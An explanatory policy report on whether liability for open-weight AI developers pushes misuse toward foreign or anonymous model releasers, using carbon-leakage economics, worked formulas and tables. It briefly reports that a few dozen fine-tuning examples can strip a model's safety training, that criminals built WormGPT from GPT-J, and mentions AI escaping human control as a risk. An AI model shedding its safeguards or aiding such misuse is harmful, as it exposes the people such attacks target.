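# Regulatory Leakage from Liability for Open-Weight AI Developers

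## Open weights, liability and the reach of national law

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When someone uses such a model to commit fraud or break into a computer network, the victims may want to sue the developer who published it, and a country can write its law to give them a fair chance of winning. Only developers within reach of that country's courts then have a reason to take more care or publish less. Regulatory leakage is the increase in harm that a rule causes outside the group it regulates. For example, if a company in California holds back a model and the people who wanted it download one from a developer beyond the law's reach, some of the risk moves to that developer's model. Whether liability for open-weight developers makes the world safer depends a good deal on how much of the risk moves in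 this way.

### What happens when a developer publishes weights

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private, so the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these releases from open-source software.

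A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that the developer can then watch for suspicious requests, verify users' identities and cut off customers who misbehave. None of these controls work once someone has downloaded the weights to their own computer. The refusals that developers train into a model are also easy to remove there. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can strip out a model's safeguards in minutes.

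Developers also cannot recall open weights once they are published. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy posted elsewhere or saved on a disk. Developers cannot force a fix onto existing copies either, because each holder decides whether to install an update.

National borders do little to stop the spread of open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but once its weights are released, anyone can copy them by downloading a file. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of many models on consumer hardware, so a user who has the file needs no further contact with the country it came from. According to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, Italian authorities banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app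 within 72 hours in 2025, but the weights of its models remained free to download.

### How liability deters

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. In the United States it comes mostly from tort law, the body of judge-made rules on civil wrongs, and Ramakrishnan holds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Suppose a criminal uses a published model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. *Liability and Risk Management*, from the legal directory Super Lawyers, sets out the elements of negligence that the hospital would have to prove. The hospital must show that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others and breached it, perhaps by publishing the model without testing how well it could hack. It must also show that the breach caused an injury for which the court can award damages, and that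 the injury was a reasonably foreseeable result. Under strict liability, which some scholars prefer for AI, the hospital would not have to prove a breach.

The main difficulty in holding developers of open-weight models liable is proving causation. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) points out that a developer who publishes a model "as is" and gives up control can argue that someone else caused any later harm. Open licences almost always disclaim liability, and American courts generally refuse recovery in tort for purely financial loss. The paper concludes that the most irreversible kind of release may carry the least legal risk. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and imposes liability without fault, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Strong liability for open-weight developers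 therefore largely does not exist yet, and legislators or courts would have to create it.

A developer that expects to bear the full cost of an accident will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But no developer can pay more than it has. In Ramakrishnan's example, a firm with $5 billion in assets faces a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion and can choose among increasingly expensive safety regimes. The last three columns of the table below show the results under strict liability.

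| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Damages the firm expects to pay | Cost plus damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

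Everyone else would prefer the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. The firm picks the basic regime because its own losses are capped at $5 billion, however bad the catastrophe. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here than strict liability. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the firm can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it would expect to bear under the basic regime. Even under negligence, the comprehensive regime would not be worthwhile for the firm, because it costs more than the damages the firm could expect to pay if it took no care at all.

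Now suppose there are no assets a court can seize. Expected damages are then zero in every row, and the cheapest choice is to take no precautions. Switching from strict liability to negligence does not help, because someone who would not pay damages anyway gains nothing from a defence against them.

### Releasers the courts cannot reach

Liability can deter only if victims can identify the defendant, a court has authority over that defendant, and the defendant has property that victims can collect from. An unreachable releaser is a party that publishes weights but does not meet all three conditions.

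The familiar case is a developer that releases its model from abroad. CEPS gives the example of DeepSeek, whose January 2025 launch set off investigations in 13 jurisdictions, and takes the episode as proof of how hard it is to enforce European rules against a developer outside Europe. Regulators opened those investigations, but a plaintiff seeking damages would face the same difficulty with a company whose people and money are in China. Other foreign developers may be easier to reach. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, sells cloud services in many countries and so has property abroad that a court might seize.

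Anonymous releasers are harder to document. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reportedly leaked before its official release. A victim could have sued Meta, but suing whoever posted the files would have required finding them first. The example is weak because Meta was about to publish the same weights itself. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

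A developer may also be within a court's reach but have no money to pay damages. EleutherAI was a loose collective of volunteers when it published a model called GPT-J in 2021. Criminals later used it to build WormGPT, a tool for writing malicious software and convincing phishing emails. Nobel and colleagues observe that community projects typically have neither the reserves nor the insurance to absorb a lawsuit. They worry that liability could crush such projects, and they may be right that a suit would frighten volunteers off, but it would not compensate many victims.

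### Leakage and regulatory arbitrage

People who discuss AI rules across different countries talk more often about regulatory arbitrage than regulatory leakage. Arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it. In its usual form, as United Nations University describes it, developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome move their work somewhere more permissive.

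*AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, gives the fullest account of arbitrage in AI regulation. They argue that governments and companies face a trade-off. If each country keeps its own rules, companies can exploit the differences; if countries close those gaps by insisting on control of their own markets, the world splits into separate regimes and everyone loses economies of scale. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government either steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. A company that finds the result too burdensome can leave the market. Their example of arbitrage is President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several of his predecessor's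 AI safety measures and which they say may invite companies to shift operations to the United States. This is a forecast about incentives, and they do not name a company that moved.

Leakage can occur even if no firm relocates or evades the law. Suppose an American developer decides that publishing its next model is too great a legal risk, and a programmer in Ohio who would have used it downloads a Chinese model instead. The harm from releases that American law cannot reach may then increase. The idea of leakage comes from climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can increase emissions in another.

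Leakage can happen through arbitrage, when a firm moves abroad and publishes the same weights from there, taking all of the risk with it. It can also happen when users switch suppliers, which a government will miss if it treats leakage as a kind of arbitrage and looks only for firms that relocate. The game that Lancieri and colleagues describe does not account for this switching. In it, when a company withdraws, the country's citizens gain protection and may lose access to the newest technology. That is true of a service that the company can switch off at the border. But if the product is a file and another supplier offers a similar one, citizens may keep most of the access and lose most of the protection.

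### The displacement argument

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, has made the most explicit case that restrictions on open-weight models move risk instead of reducing it. The argument has six steps, all empirical.

1. Most countries and organisations cannot train frontier models and have to use someone else's. The evidence here is good. One count that Gomes cites found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance.
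2. Demand survives a restriction. Gomes points to a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using AI tools their employer had prohibited. Those were public chatbots at work, some way from a person looking for downloadable weights.
3. Suppliers outside the restriction can meet the demand. DeepSeek produced its R1 model under American controls on chip exports, and this is probably the strongest single fact in the paper.
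4. Users go to those suppliers. The evidence is mostly indirect. American authorities, for example, broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips in about seven months. That shows buyers getting round a control on hardware, and says little about whether users replace one withheld model with another.
5. Oversight is weaker where the users end up.
6. The loss of oversight does enough damage to offset what the restriction achieved. Gomes offers no estimate.

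These assume that a regulator should count harm from foreign models as heavily as harm from the developers it governs, a judgement that no data could settle.

The fifth step is weaker for open weights. Gomes describes activity leaving "partially auditable environments", which fits a user who gives up a monitored online service. But someone who runs a Chinese model on a home computer because an American one was withheld would have been unmonitored either way. For such users, the relevant question is whether the Chinese model is more or less dangerous than the American one.

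Gomes is also more careful in the body of the paper than at the end. In the section on objections, Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially where capabilities are extreme, and says only that displacement may offset the gain if governments provide no supervised alternative. In the conclusion, Gomes says without qualification that closing access displaces the problem, but the evidence supports the earlier, qualified claim.

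Gomes supports some liability, recommending that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm. Liability makes releasing a model more expensive without prohibiting it, so a developer may test more thoroughly and publish anyway. The paper's argument about restrictions therefore extends to liability only if liability leads developers within the law's reach to withhold models. Other writers come close to this argument but do not complete it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a single bad court ruling could set the American industry back by well over a month in its competition with China, but the concern there is national advantage. Nobel and colleagues say that users elsewhere may turn to other ecosystems if American systems stay too closed, and they are concerned about the loss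 of American influence.

The opposing position is that withholding a model still reduces risk when the substitutes are weaker, arrive later or are harder to use, so some leakage is no reason to give up on liability. Its supporters can also cite Bengio and colleagues, who warn that each release may look harmless compared with what is already public, but that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases.

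Numbers would help settle this. A published model or estimate of leakage from open-weight liability may exist, but none has come to light. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) comes closest. It models a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose model and a firm that fine-tunes that model for a particular use. The regulator chooses how open a model must be to count as open source and how heavy the penalty is for falling short. The general-purpose model's baseline performance determines which of these two choices changes the creator's decision about release. The theory covers what one developer releases under a rule and does not include a rival outside the regulator's reach to whom users might switch. Any estimate of leakage therefore has to draw on research in neighbouring fields, and economists have studied leakage most in connection with carbon prices.

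## How carbon leakage is modelled and measured

A carbon price makes firms pay for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments set one with a tax or by issuing a limited number of permits that firms can trade, which is how the European Union's Emissions Trading System has worked since 2005. A steelmaker in Germany then bears a cost that a steelmaker in India does not, so emissions may rise in India and offset part of the German cut. Climate economists measure this with the leakage rate, which is the rise in emissions the policy causes outside the regulated group divided by the cut inside it. If European firms emit 100 million tons less and the policy causes firms elsewhere to emit 20 million tons more, the leakage rate is 20% and global emissions fall by 80 million tons. At a rate of 100%, global emissions do not change, and above 100% they rise.

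Only emissions that the policy causes count as leakage. Indian emissions might have risen anyway as the economy grew, so every estimate depends on a comparison with what emissions would have been without the policy, which nobody observed.

### How emissions move abroad

The most familiar route is lost market share. The carbon price raises the German firm's costs, the firm produces less, and some of its customers buy Indian steel. Over a longer period, the German firm may also build its next plant in India. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, treats both as effects of competition, though the evidence is much stronger for relocated investment than for lost sales.

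Emissions can also leak without any firm losing a customer. When Europeans burn less coal and oil, world fuel prices fall and people elsewhere burn more. *Competitiveness and Leakage Concerns and Border Carbon Adjustments* (Zhang, 2012) reports that fuel prices cause more of the leakage than competition does in virtually all simulations that include both. In one simulation of an American carbon tax, shifts in production caused 18% to 38% of the leakage for most energy-intensive sectors, and the rest came through fuel prices.

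Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, tested which route drives leakage in published simulations. They built one small model in which countries compete to sell energy-intensive goods and another in which they buy fuel on a shared world market. If fuel producers can easily change how much they extract, leakage rises in the competition model, because foreign factories can get the fuel they need to expand. It falls in the fuel model, because producers respond to weaker demand by extracting less, so the fuel price hardly drops. The fuel model's predictions fitted the published simulations better.

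Technology can reduce leakage. A carbon price gives firms a reason to invent ways of using less energy, and foreign firms may copy these methods. Gerlagh and Kuik added this effect to a large simulation and found that leakage became negative at moderate levels of copying, meaning that emissions fell abroad as well as at home. Their result shows what could happen, but none of the after-the-fact studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed measured the effect.

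### A market with two firms

Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, works out how much leakage to expect from lost market share in a single industry. In the simplest case, two firms make identical steel, but only one has to pay the carbon price. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking the other's output as given, and the price of steel falls as total output rises.

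Suppose the regulated firm makes x units and the unregulated firm makes y, the price is 100 − x − y, and each unit costs 10 to make. The unregulated firm's profit is its margin times its output, or (90 − x − y) × y. That profit is highest when 90 − x − 2y = 0, which gives:

y = 45 − x/2

For every unit the regulated firm cuts, its rival therefore makes half a unit more. The rival does not replace the whole unit because each extra unit lowers the price it earns on everything it sells.

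Before the carbon price, both firms make 30 units and steel sells for 40. The carbon price raises the regulated firm's cost per unit from 10 to 25. It cuts production to 20 units, the unregulated firm expands to 35, and the steel price rises to 45. The unregulated firm has replaced 5 of the 10 lost units, so output leakage is 50%. Ritz shows that leakage is 50% for any straight demand line, whatever the size of the carbon price or the firms' original market shares.

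Carbon leakage equals output leakage multiplied by relative emissions intensity, which is the unregulated firm's emissions per unit of steel divided by the regulated firm's. If the two firms' plants are equally dirty, carbon leakage is also 50%. If the unregulated firm's plant is twice as dirty, carbon leakage is 100% and the policy does not reduce total emissions. Output leakage rises with the number of unregulated firms, because each one takes a share of the business without considering the others' profits. With N unregulated firms, it is N/(N + 1).

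| Unregulated firms | Lost output they replace | Leakage if equally dirty | Leakage if twice as dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 150% |
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 180% |

The table assumes that regulated firms can cut emissions only by making less steel. In practice they can also make it more cleanly, which increases the cut at home without giving rivals any extra business. Suppose both firms in the example start at 2 tons of carbon dioxide per unit, and the regulated firm gets down to 1.6 as part of the same rise in costs. Its emissions fall from 60 tons to 32, while the rival's rise by 10, so leakage drops from 50% to about 36%. Ritz's general formula is:

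L = (relative emissions intensity × output leakage) ÷ (1 + r × (1/q − 1))

Here r is the proportion by which regulated firms reduce their emissions per unit of output, and q is the proportion by which they reduce output. The leakage rate is small when a policy leads firms to cut emissions per unit a lot and output only a little.

Ritz applied this model to the European market for cold-rolled sheet steel, which had twelve suppliers inside the EU and three outside. The outside suppliers had 15% of the market, but in the model they replaced about 75% of the output that EU firms lost. Carbon leakage was also around 75% if EU firms did not cut their emissions per ton, and 25% to 30%, or much higher, if they cut them by less than a fifth.

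Modelled leakage depends on how firms compete. If firms sell identical products and undercut each other on price, the regulated firm loses all its customers and output leakage is 100%. Leakage is lower when the products differ. In Ritz's quantity-setting model with a single outside rival, output leakage falls from 50% to 25% when the products are half as substitutable.

### Simulated leakage rates

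Most published leakage rates come from computable general equilibrium models, which are large simulations in which households and industries in many countries adjust to new prices until supply equals demand in every market. These models can therefore include the effects of fuel prices and trade together. *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?* (Elliott and Fullerton, 2013) gives a typical range of 15% to 25% for a simulated carbon tax on the industrialised countries with targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, with more leakage at higher taxes. Other research groups it cites found leakage of about 10% for Kyoto and 15% for a one-fifth cut in emissions across the rich countries of the OECD.

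Chen and colleagues pooled 25 simulation studies, including some that model only one industry, and found average leakage of 27%, with estimates ranging from −8% to 90%. Estimated leakage fell by almost five points when the carbon price covered an extra ten percentage points of global emissions. The level of the carbon price made almost no difference.

The best-known high estimate is from *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005), which found rates as high as 130% under one market structure. Babiker assumed that a few large firms dominate energy-intensive industry and that their unit costs fall as they produce more. As production moves abroad, unit costs therefore fall there and rise at home, which encourages more production to move. Babiker also treated goods from different countries as identical. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), thought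 such outcomes unlikely. Energy-intensive industries that trade internationally produced only 15% to 20% of industrialised countries' emissions, and governments tended to exempt or protect them. Transport costs and differences between products also favour local suppliers. These are good reasons to doubt a rate of 130% for carbon, but they concern goods such as steel and cement, whereas open model weights have no transport costs because anyone can download them.

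At the other extreme, *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) showed that leakage can be negative even if no technology spreads. Its model has two sectors that use carbon and capital, and the total supply of capital is fixed. If a carbon tax applies only to power stations, electricity becomes more expensive, so consumers buy more of other goods, which is ordinary leakage. But power companies also invest in wind turbines, and the capital comes from the other industries, which shrink and emit less.

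Which effect is larger depends on how easily consumers and firms can switch. The change in the untaxed sector's emissions is proportional to s − t, where s measures how readily consumers swap one good for the other and t measures how readily taxed firms replace carbon with capital. In one of Fullerton and colleagues' numerical examples, consumers are reluctant to switch (s = 0.5) and firms are flexible (t = 2), so a 10% increase in the tax reduces emissions in the untaxed sector by about 4%. They accept, however, that when two countries sell the same traded good, such as steel, a tax in one always increases leakage.

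Elliott and Fullerton point out that most large simulations could not have shown this effect because they do not let capital or labour move between countries. When Elliott and Fullerton simulated a tax on electricity alone, with capital free to move between industries, total leakage ranged from highly positive to slightly negative, depending on how easily consumers and firms could switch.

Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2013) found in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy* that every case of negative leakage in their model comes with a welfare loss, because both sectors produce less and people have less of everything. A low leakage rate can therefore be a sign that a policy causes a large welfare loss. The calculation leaves out the benefit of a cooler climate, so it does not show that such a policy is a mistake. Positive leakage sometimes comes with a welfare gain, when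 the new tax corrects an imbalance between two sectors that were already taxed at different rates.

### Evidence from the European carbon market

Early empirical studies of the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) mostly found no leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, looked at the carbon embodied in traded goods and found no evidence that the policy had shifted it. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, used companies' own reports of where they emitted between 2007 and 2014. If multinationals had been moving high-emission production out of Europe, their emissions elsewhere should have risen, but they found no significant sign of this.

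In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025) found that the EU Emissions Trading System led regulated French manufacturers to cut emissions by 14% to 16% without producing less. They also tested for outsourcing. A firm that starts buying in its most carbon-intensive parts adds less value itself, but the researchers found no such fall, according to a summary by Microeconomic Insights. The firms seem to have invested in cleaner equipment instead.

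More recently, Wang and Kuusi (2024), in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, did find some leakage using newer trade data. The newest study of European trade to find leakage, *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025), examined where French manufacturers bought materials such as steel, glass and chemicals between 2000 and 2019, using products outside the trading system as a comparison. For the average manufacturer, the share of regulated imports that came from outside the EU rose from 29.7% to 34%. The shift became significant only from 2013, which may be why Naegele and Zaklan, whose data ended in 2011, found no leakage.

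Unlike Colmer and colleagues, Coster and colleagues followed every manufacturer that buys regulated materials. Most of these manufacturers do not have to hold permits themselves. A regulated steelmaker can stay where it is and outsource nothing while its customers gradually buy more steel from abroad, which a study of only the regulated firms could easily miss. Coster and colleagues found a change in purchasing, but they say their analysis cannot establish the effect on global emissions.

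De Santis, Guerriero and colleagues, however, found that imports between countries in the European system rose by 11% to 33% relative to non-participants, perhaps because firms prefer suppliers whose future rules they can predict. This seems to conflict with the finding that French manufacturers turned to suppliers outside Europe, and nobody has yet reconciled the two.

The strongest observed effect is on investment. Chen and colleagues pooled four studies and found that carbon markets significantly increased investment outside the regulated area. In China's regional trial schemes, firms began setting up subsidiaries elsewhere within about three years, even though the carbon price averaged only $5 a ton. The studies count subsidiaries and investments, so their results cannot be converted into a leakage rate in tons.

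### Why simulated and observed rates differ

Part of the gap arises because the two kinds of research measure different things. Simulations can include the worldwide effects of cheaper fuel, but studies that compare regulated firms with unregulated ones can't, because both groups face the same world fuel price. If fuel prices account for 62% to 82% of leakage, as in the American simulation that Zhang cites, then only about 4 to 8 percentage points of a simulated 20% leakage rate come from trade. A trade study that finds little or no leakage therefore contradicts the simulations less than it seems to.

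The real policy was also milder than the simulated ones. European governments gave vulnerable industries most of their permits free, and for years there were more permits than firms needed. Simulations usually assume that firms pay the full price, and they compare the economy before and after everyone has adjusted. That adjustment could take decades in an industry such as steelmaking, which has to build blast furnaces.

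Simulations can also underestimate leakage. Most assume that capital stays in its own country, which rules out the relocated investment that researchers have since observed. Caron (2022) considered both bodies of evidence and concluded that leakage averages 10% to 30% across whole economies and is much higher in some sectors. That seems a fair summary for carbon.

Electricity is the exception. Some American states price carbon from power stations while their neighbours do not, and Chen and colleagues found reasonable agreement between simulations and observations that leakage occurs in this setting. One simulation of California's scheme gave a leakage rate of 45%. Leakage is easy because electricity from Nevada can replace electricity from California, and the power lines to carry it already exist.

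### Carbon and model weights compared

The clear counterpart to lost market share in AI is users switching from a withheld American model to a Chinese one. But Ritz's two-firm model needs some changes to fit this case. The unregulated steelmaker replaces only half of the lost output because it does not want to drive down its own price. A developer that gives its weights away has no price to protect, and it does not have to build a new plant, because copies of one file can serve everyone who wants it. The price also does not rise and discourage some users, as it does with steel.

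Leakage depends on whether users find the substitute good enough. Ritz's result for products that differ is therefore a better guide than the 50% benchmark. For models of similar ability, electricity is probably a better comparison than steel. If the withheld model can do something no other model can, leakage may be very low at first.

The counterpart to relative emissions intensity is how much harm each model does per unit of use, which is much harder to measure. An engineer can calculate the carbon dioxide from a ton of steel, and a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. With an AI model, a handful of users may do most of the harm, so the share of users who switch could be a poor guide to the share of harm that moves. If 90% of hobbyists switch to a foreign model but the few serious criminals cannot get it to do what they need, leakage in downloads is high and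 leakage in harm is low. The opposite could happen if criminals are more willing than hobbyists to put up with an awkward substitute.

Investment might also move. Chen and colleagues note that relocation is more common in industries with less capital tied up in one place. A developer can rent computing power and publish from almost anywhere, so it may find it easier to move than a steelmaker would. But to escape liability, it would have to put its assets beyond the court's reach, which may be difficult if it still wants American customers and investors.

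The fuel-price channel has no close counterpart for open-weight models. Downloading a model does not use it up, so when people in one country stop, it does not become cheaper or more plentiful elsewhere. The nearest equivalent is computing power. If liability led developers to train fewer models, they would need fewer chips, and developers abroad might get them for less. But a developer that withholds its weights can still train the model and sell access to it online, so its demand for chips would hardly change. Because fuel prices produce most of the leakage in carbon simulations, the familiar 15% to 25% range should not be used as an estimate for AI.

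Technology spreads in both cases, but published weights are themselves a technology that other developers can build on. A foreign developer can fine-tune an American model, or use its outputs to train a new one. Withholding the model may therefore slow releases that the courts cannot reach, which would be a form of negative leakage. Liability could also lead developers to invent better safeguards, which is closer to the climate version. Foreign developers who want safe models might adopt these safeguards, but anyone with the weights can still remove them.

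The mechanism that Fullerton and colleagues describe is less promising. It would require developers covered by the law to staff their safety work with engineers hired away from developers it doesn't cover. It is also weakest when the two groups' products are close substitutes, which is when leakage is most worrying. Their later finding about welfare is still relevant, because if liability reduced harm from AI everywhere by leaving everyone with fewer useful models, the loss of those models would have to be weighed against the reduction in harm.

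Carbon leakage is also easier to reverse than leakage from AI liability. If too much production moves abroad, a government can lower its carbon price, and some production may return. Foreign factories emit only while they are running, but weights published to fill a gap remain available after the government repeals the law that created it.

The leakage rate therefore depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose liability keeps a model off the market, and a year later an equally dangerous foreign substitute appears and takes over all the use the original would have had. Leakage is zero in the first year but 80% over five years, if use would have been the same every year.

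## How to calculate the net effect on global risk

Nobody has measured the harm from open-weight models well enough to calculate a leakage rate for them. The calculation is simple, though, and it shows which facts would make liability increase global risk. The formulas below illustrate the calculation with hypothetical numbers.

### The basic formula

Suppose liability leads a reachable developer to withhold a model that would have caused an expected harm of H. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss counts as $100 million. Some people who wanted the model give up or make do with older tools. The rest turn to substitutes, which we assume for simplicity all come from unreachable releasers.

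The displacement share, d, is the share of the withheld model's use that moves to substitutes. The relative hazard, k, is the expected harm from each unit of use of the substitute divided by that of the withheld model. Harm from reachable developers falls by H, and harm from unreachable releases rises by H × d × k. This gives:

L = d × k

Net change in harm = −H × (1 − dk)

Withholding the model reduces global risk if dk is below 1, makes no difference if it equals 1, and increases risk if it is above 1. In the table, H is 100 and 80% of the use moves to substitutes.

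| Relative hazard (k) | Leakage rate (L) | Fall in harm from the withheld model | Rise in harm from substitutes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 100 | 72 | −28 |
| 1.25 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 120% | 100 | 120 | +20 |

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models rather than cede the global ecosystem to China. The case in the bottom row would support this argument, because the substitute there is considerably more dangerous than the model it replaces. But withholding a model increases net risk only if k is above 1/d, not just above 1. If half of the use moves, the substitute must be more than twice as dangerous, and if a fifth of it moves, more than five times as dangerous.

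The leakage rate also doesn't measure how much harm is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Withholding a model that would have caused 1,000 units of harm prevents 100 units even at a leakage rate of 90%, which is more than the 45 units prevented by withholding a model that would have caused 50 units at a leakage rate of 10%.

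Laboratory tests of two models can give the wrong k if the analyst assumes that the same people use both. Suppose 95% of a model's users are hobbyists who cause 10 of its 100 units of harm, and the other 5% are criminals who cause 90. Everyone uses it equally often. When the developer withholds it, 90% of the hobbyists but only 20% of the criminals switch to a foreign model that is 1.25 times as dangerous when used by the same person. About 87% of users have switched, and multiplying that by 1.25 gives a leakage rate of 108%, which wrongly suggests that withholding the model increases harm. The hobbyists who switched caused only 9 units of the original harm, and the criminals who switched caused 18. Multiplying those 27 units by 1.25 gives about 34, so the true leakage rate is 34%. The correct k is the harm per use of the foreign model among people who switch, divided by the harm per use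 of the original model among all its users, which is about 0.39 here.

H is hard to estimate too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a specific scenario and estimates what its risk would be without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. It then estimates how much risk the models add. This method works better for crimes that people already commit than for an AI system escaping human control, which has no history to draw on.

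### Adding time

The basic formula assumes that a substitute is available on the day the developer decides not to publish, but one usually arrives later. The lead time, T, is how long the withheld model would have been ahead of the best available substitute.

Suppose the model would have caused 10 units of harm a month for 24 months, or 240 in total. If the developer withholds it, harm falls by 10 a month until a substitute appears in month T. After that the leakage rate is 120%, so harm is 2 a month higher than if the developer had published. Over the whole period:

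Net change in harm = −10T + 2 × (24 − T) = 48 − 12T

With no lead time, withholding the model increases harm by 48 units. With a lead time of four months, withholding prevents 40 units of harm at the start but adds 40 over the next 20 months, so total harm doesn't change. With a longer lead time, withholding reduces harm. The table gives the net change for other leakage rates.

| Lead time | L = 72% | L = 100% | L = 120% |
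|---|---|---|---|
| None | −67 | 0 | +48 |
| 4 months | −96 | −40 | 0 |
| 12 months | −154 | −120 | −96 |

For a model that would have stayed in harmful use for M months, the break-even lead time is M × (1 − 1/L). If people would have misused the model for five years, the break-even lead time is ten months at the same leakage rate of 120% (L = 1.2). M is uncertain because nobody knows in advance how quickly a model will become obsolete.

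The formula also assumes that people would have kept using the reachable developer's model after the foreign one appeared. If they would all have switched to the newer model anyway, withholding the older one saves 10 units a month until month T and changes nothing afterward, so it cannot increase risk. The case for publishing a safer model to keep users away from a more dangerous one therefore depends on the safer model being good enough to keep them.

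Delay also gives defenders time to fix software or improve their screening for dangerous DNA orders, a benefit the table leaves out. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat society's ability to withstand an attack as one factor in whether a release is acceptable, so the same model could be too dangerous this year and tolerable later. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI, which released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI gave wider access through an online interface, and it released the weights last.

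### Extra care and how it leaks

A developer facing liability might still release a model but take more precautions. Suppose the releases of all reachable developers would have caused 100 units of harm. Liability leads the developers to withhold models that account for 40 of these units, and to take precautions that cut the harm from the rest from 60 to 45. Leakage from the withheld models is 120%, so withholding them adds 8 units to global harm. The precautions remove 15, so global harm falls by 7 overall. For much the same reason, a steelmaker reduces carbon leakage when it cuts its emissions per ton of steel rather than its output.

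Leakage can also reduce the gain from extra care. If a developer makes its model harder to misuse, a criminal may look for one that is easier to misuse. Such models are likely to exist because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes, one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If 60% of the harm that the precautions prevent occurs anyway through less guarded models, the gain drops from 15 to 6, and liability increases global harm by 2 instead of reducing it by 7.

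How much of the safety gain is lost to leakage depends on what bad actors know and can do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider the reverse case, in which a company lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable but less protected rival. They argue that misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. If all three conditions hold, raising safeguards does not reduce misuse either, because every bad actor already uses the less protected model or soon will. Williams and colleagues think that bad actors may not know about the rival's model or may find it hard to switch, and that they probably would gain from combining models. Some of the benefit of extra care should therefore remain.

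However, they consider both closed and open models, and say that switching from a closed model to an open one may be relatively costly. Someone who already runs an open-weight model at home can download another much more easily, so for open-weight releases, more of the gain from care probably leaks than their general discussion suggests.

Accidents differ from deliberate misuse because a person who asks a model about chest pains isn't looking for the one with the fewest safeguards. Williams and colleagues expect harm from bad health advice, or from models that worsen a user's mental illness, to grow with the number of people exposed. If a popular model from a developer subject to liability gives better advice, its users are safer regardless of what anyone else publishes.

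### Lost defences and slower rivals

The calculation should also include the people who would have used the withheld model to prevent harm. Tse and colleagues give the example of security teams that run open-weight models on their own machines to find vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, without depending on a few closed providers. If these teams can switch to a foreign model as easily as attackers can, they lose little. But a hospital whose rules forbid Chinese software may have no good replacement, while the gang attacking it can still use a Chinese model. Attackers then recover more of what they lost than defenders do, which weakens the case for withholding the model.

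Negative leakage reduces the risk from foreign models. Withholding a model slows foreign developers who would have built on its weights, and it may also make existing foreign models less useful to criminals. If an attacker would have used an American model for one part of a job and a Chinese model for another, withholding the American model reduces the harm done with the Chinese one.

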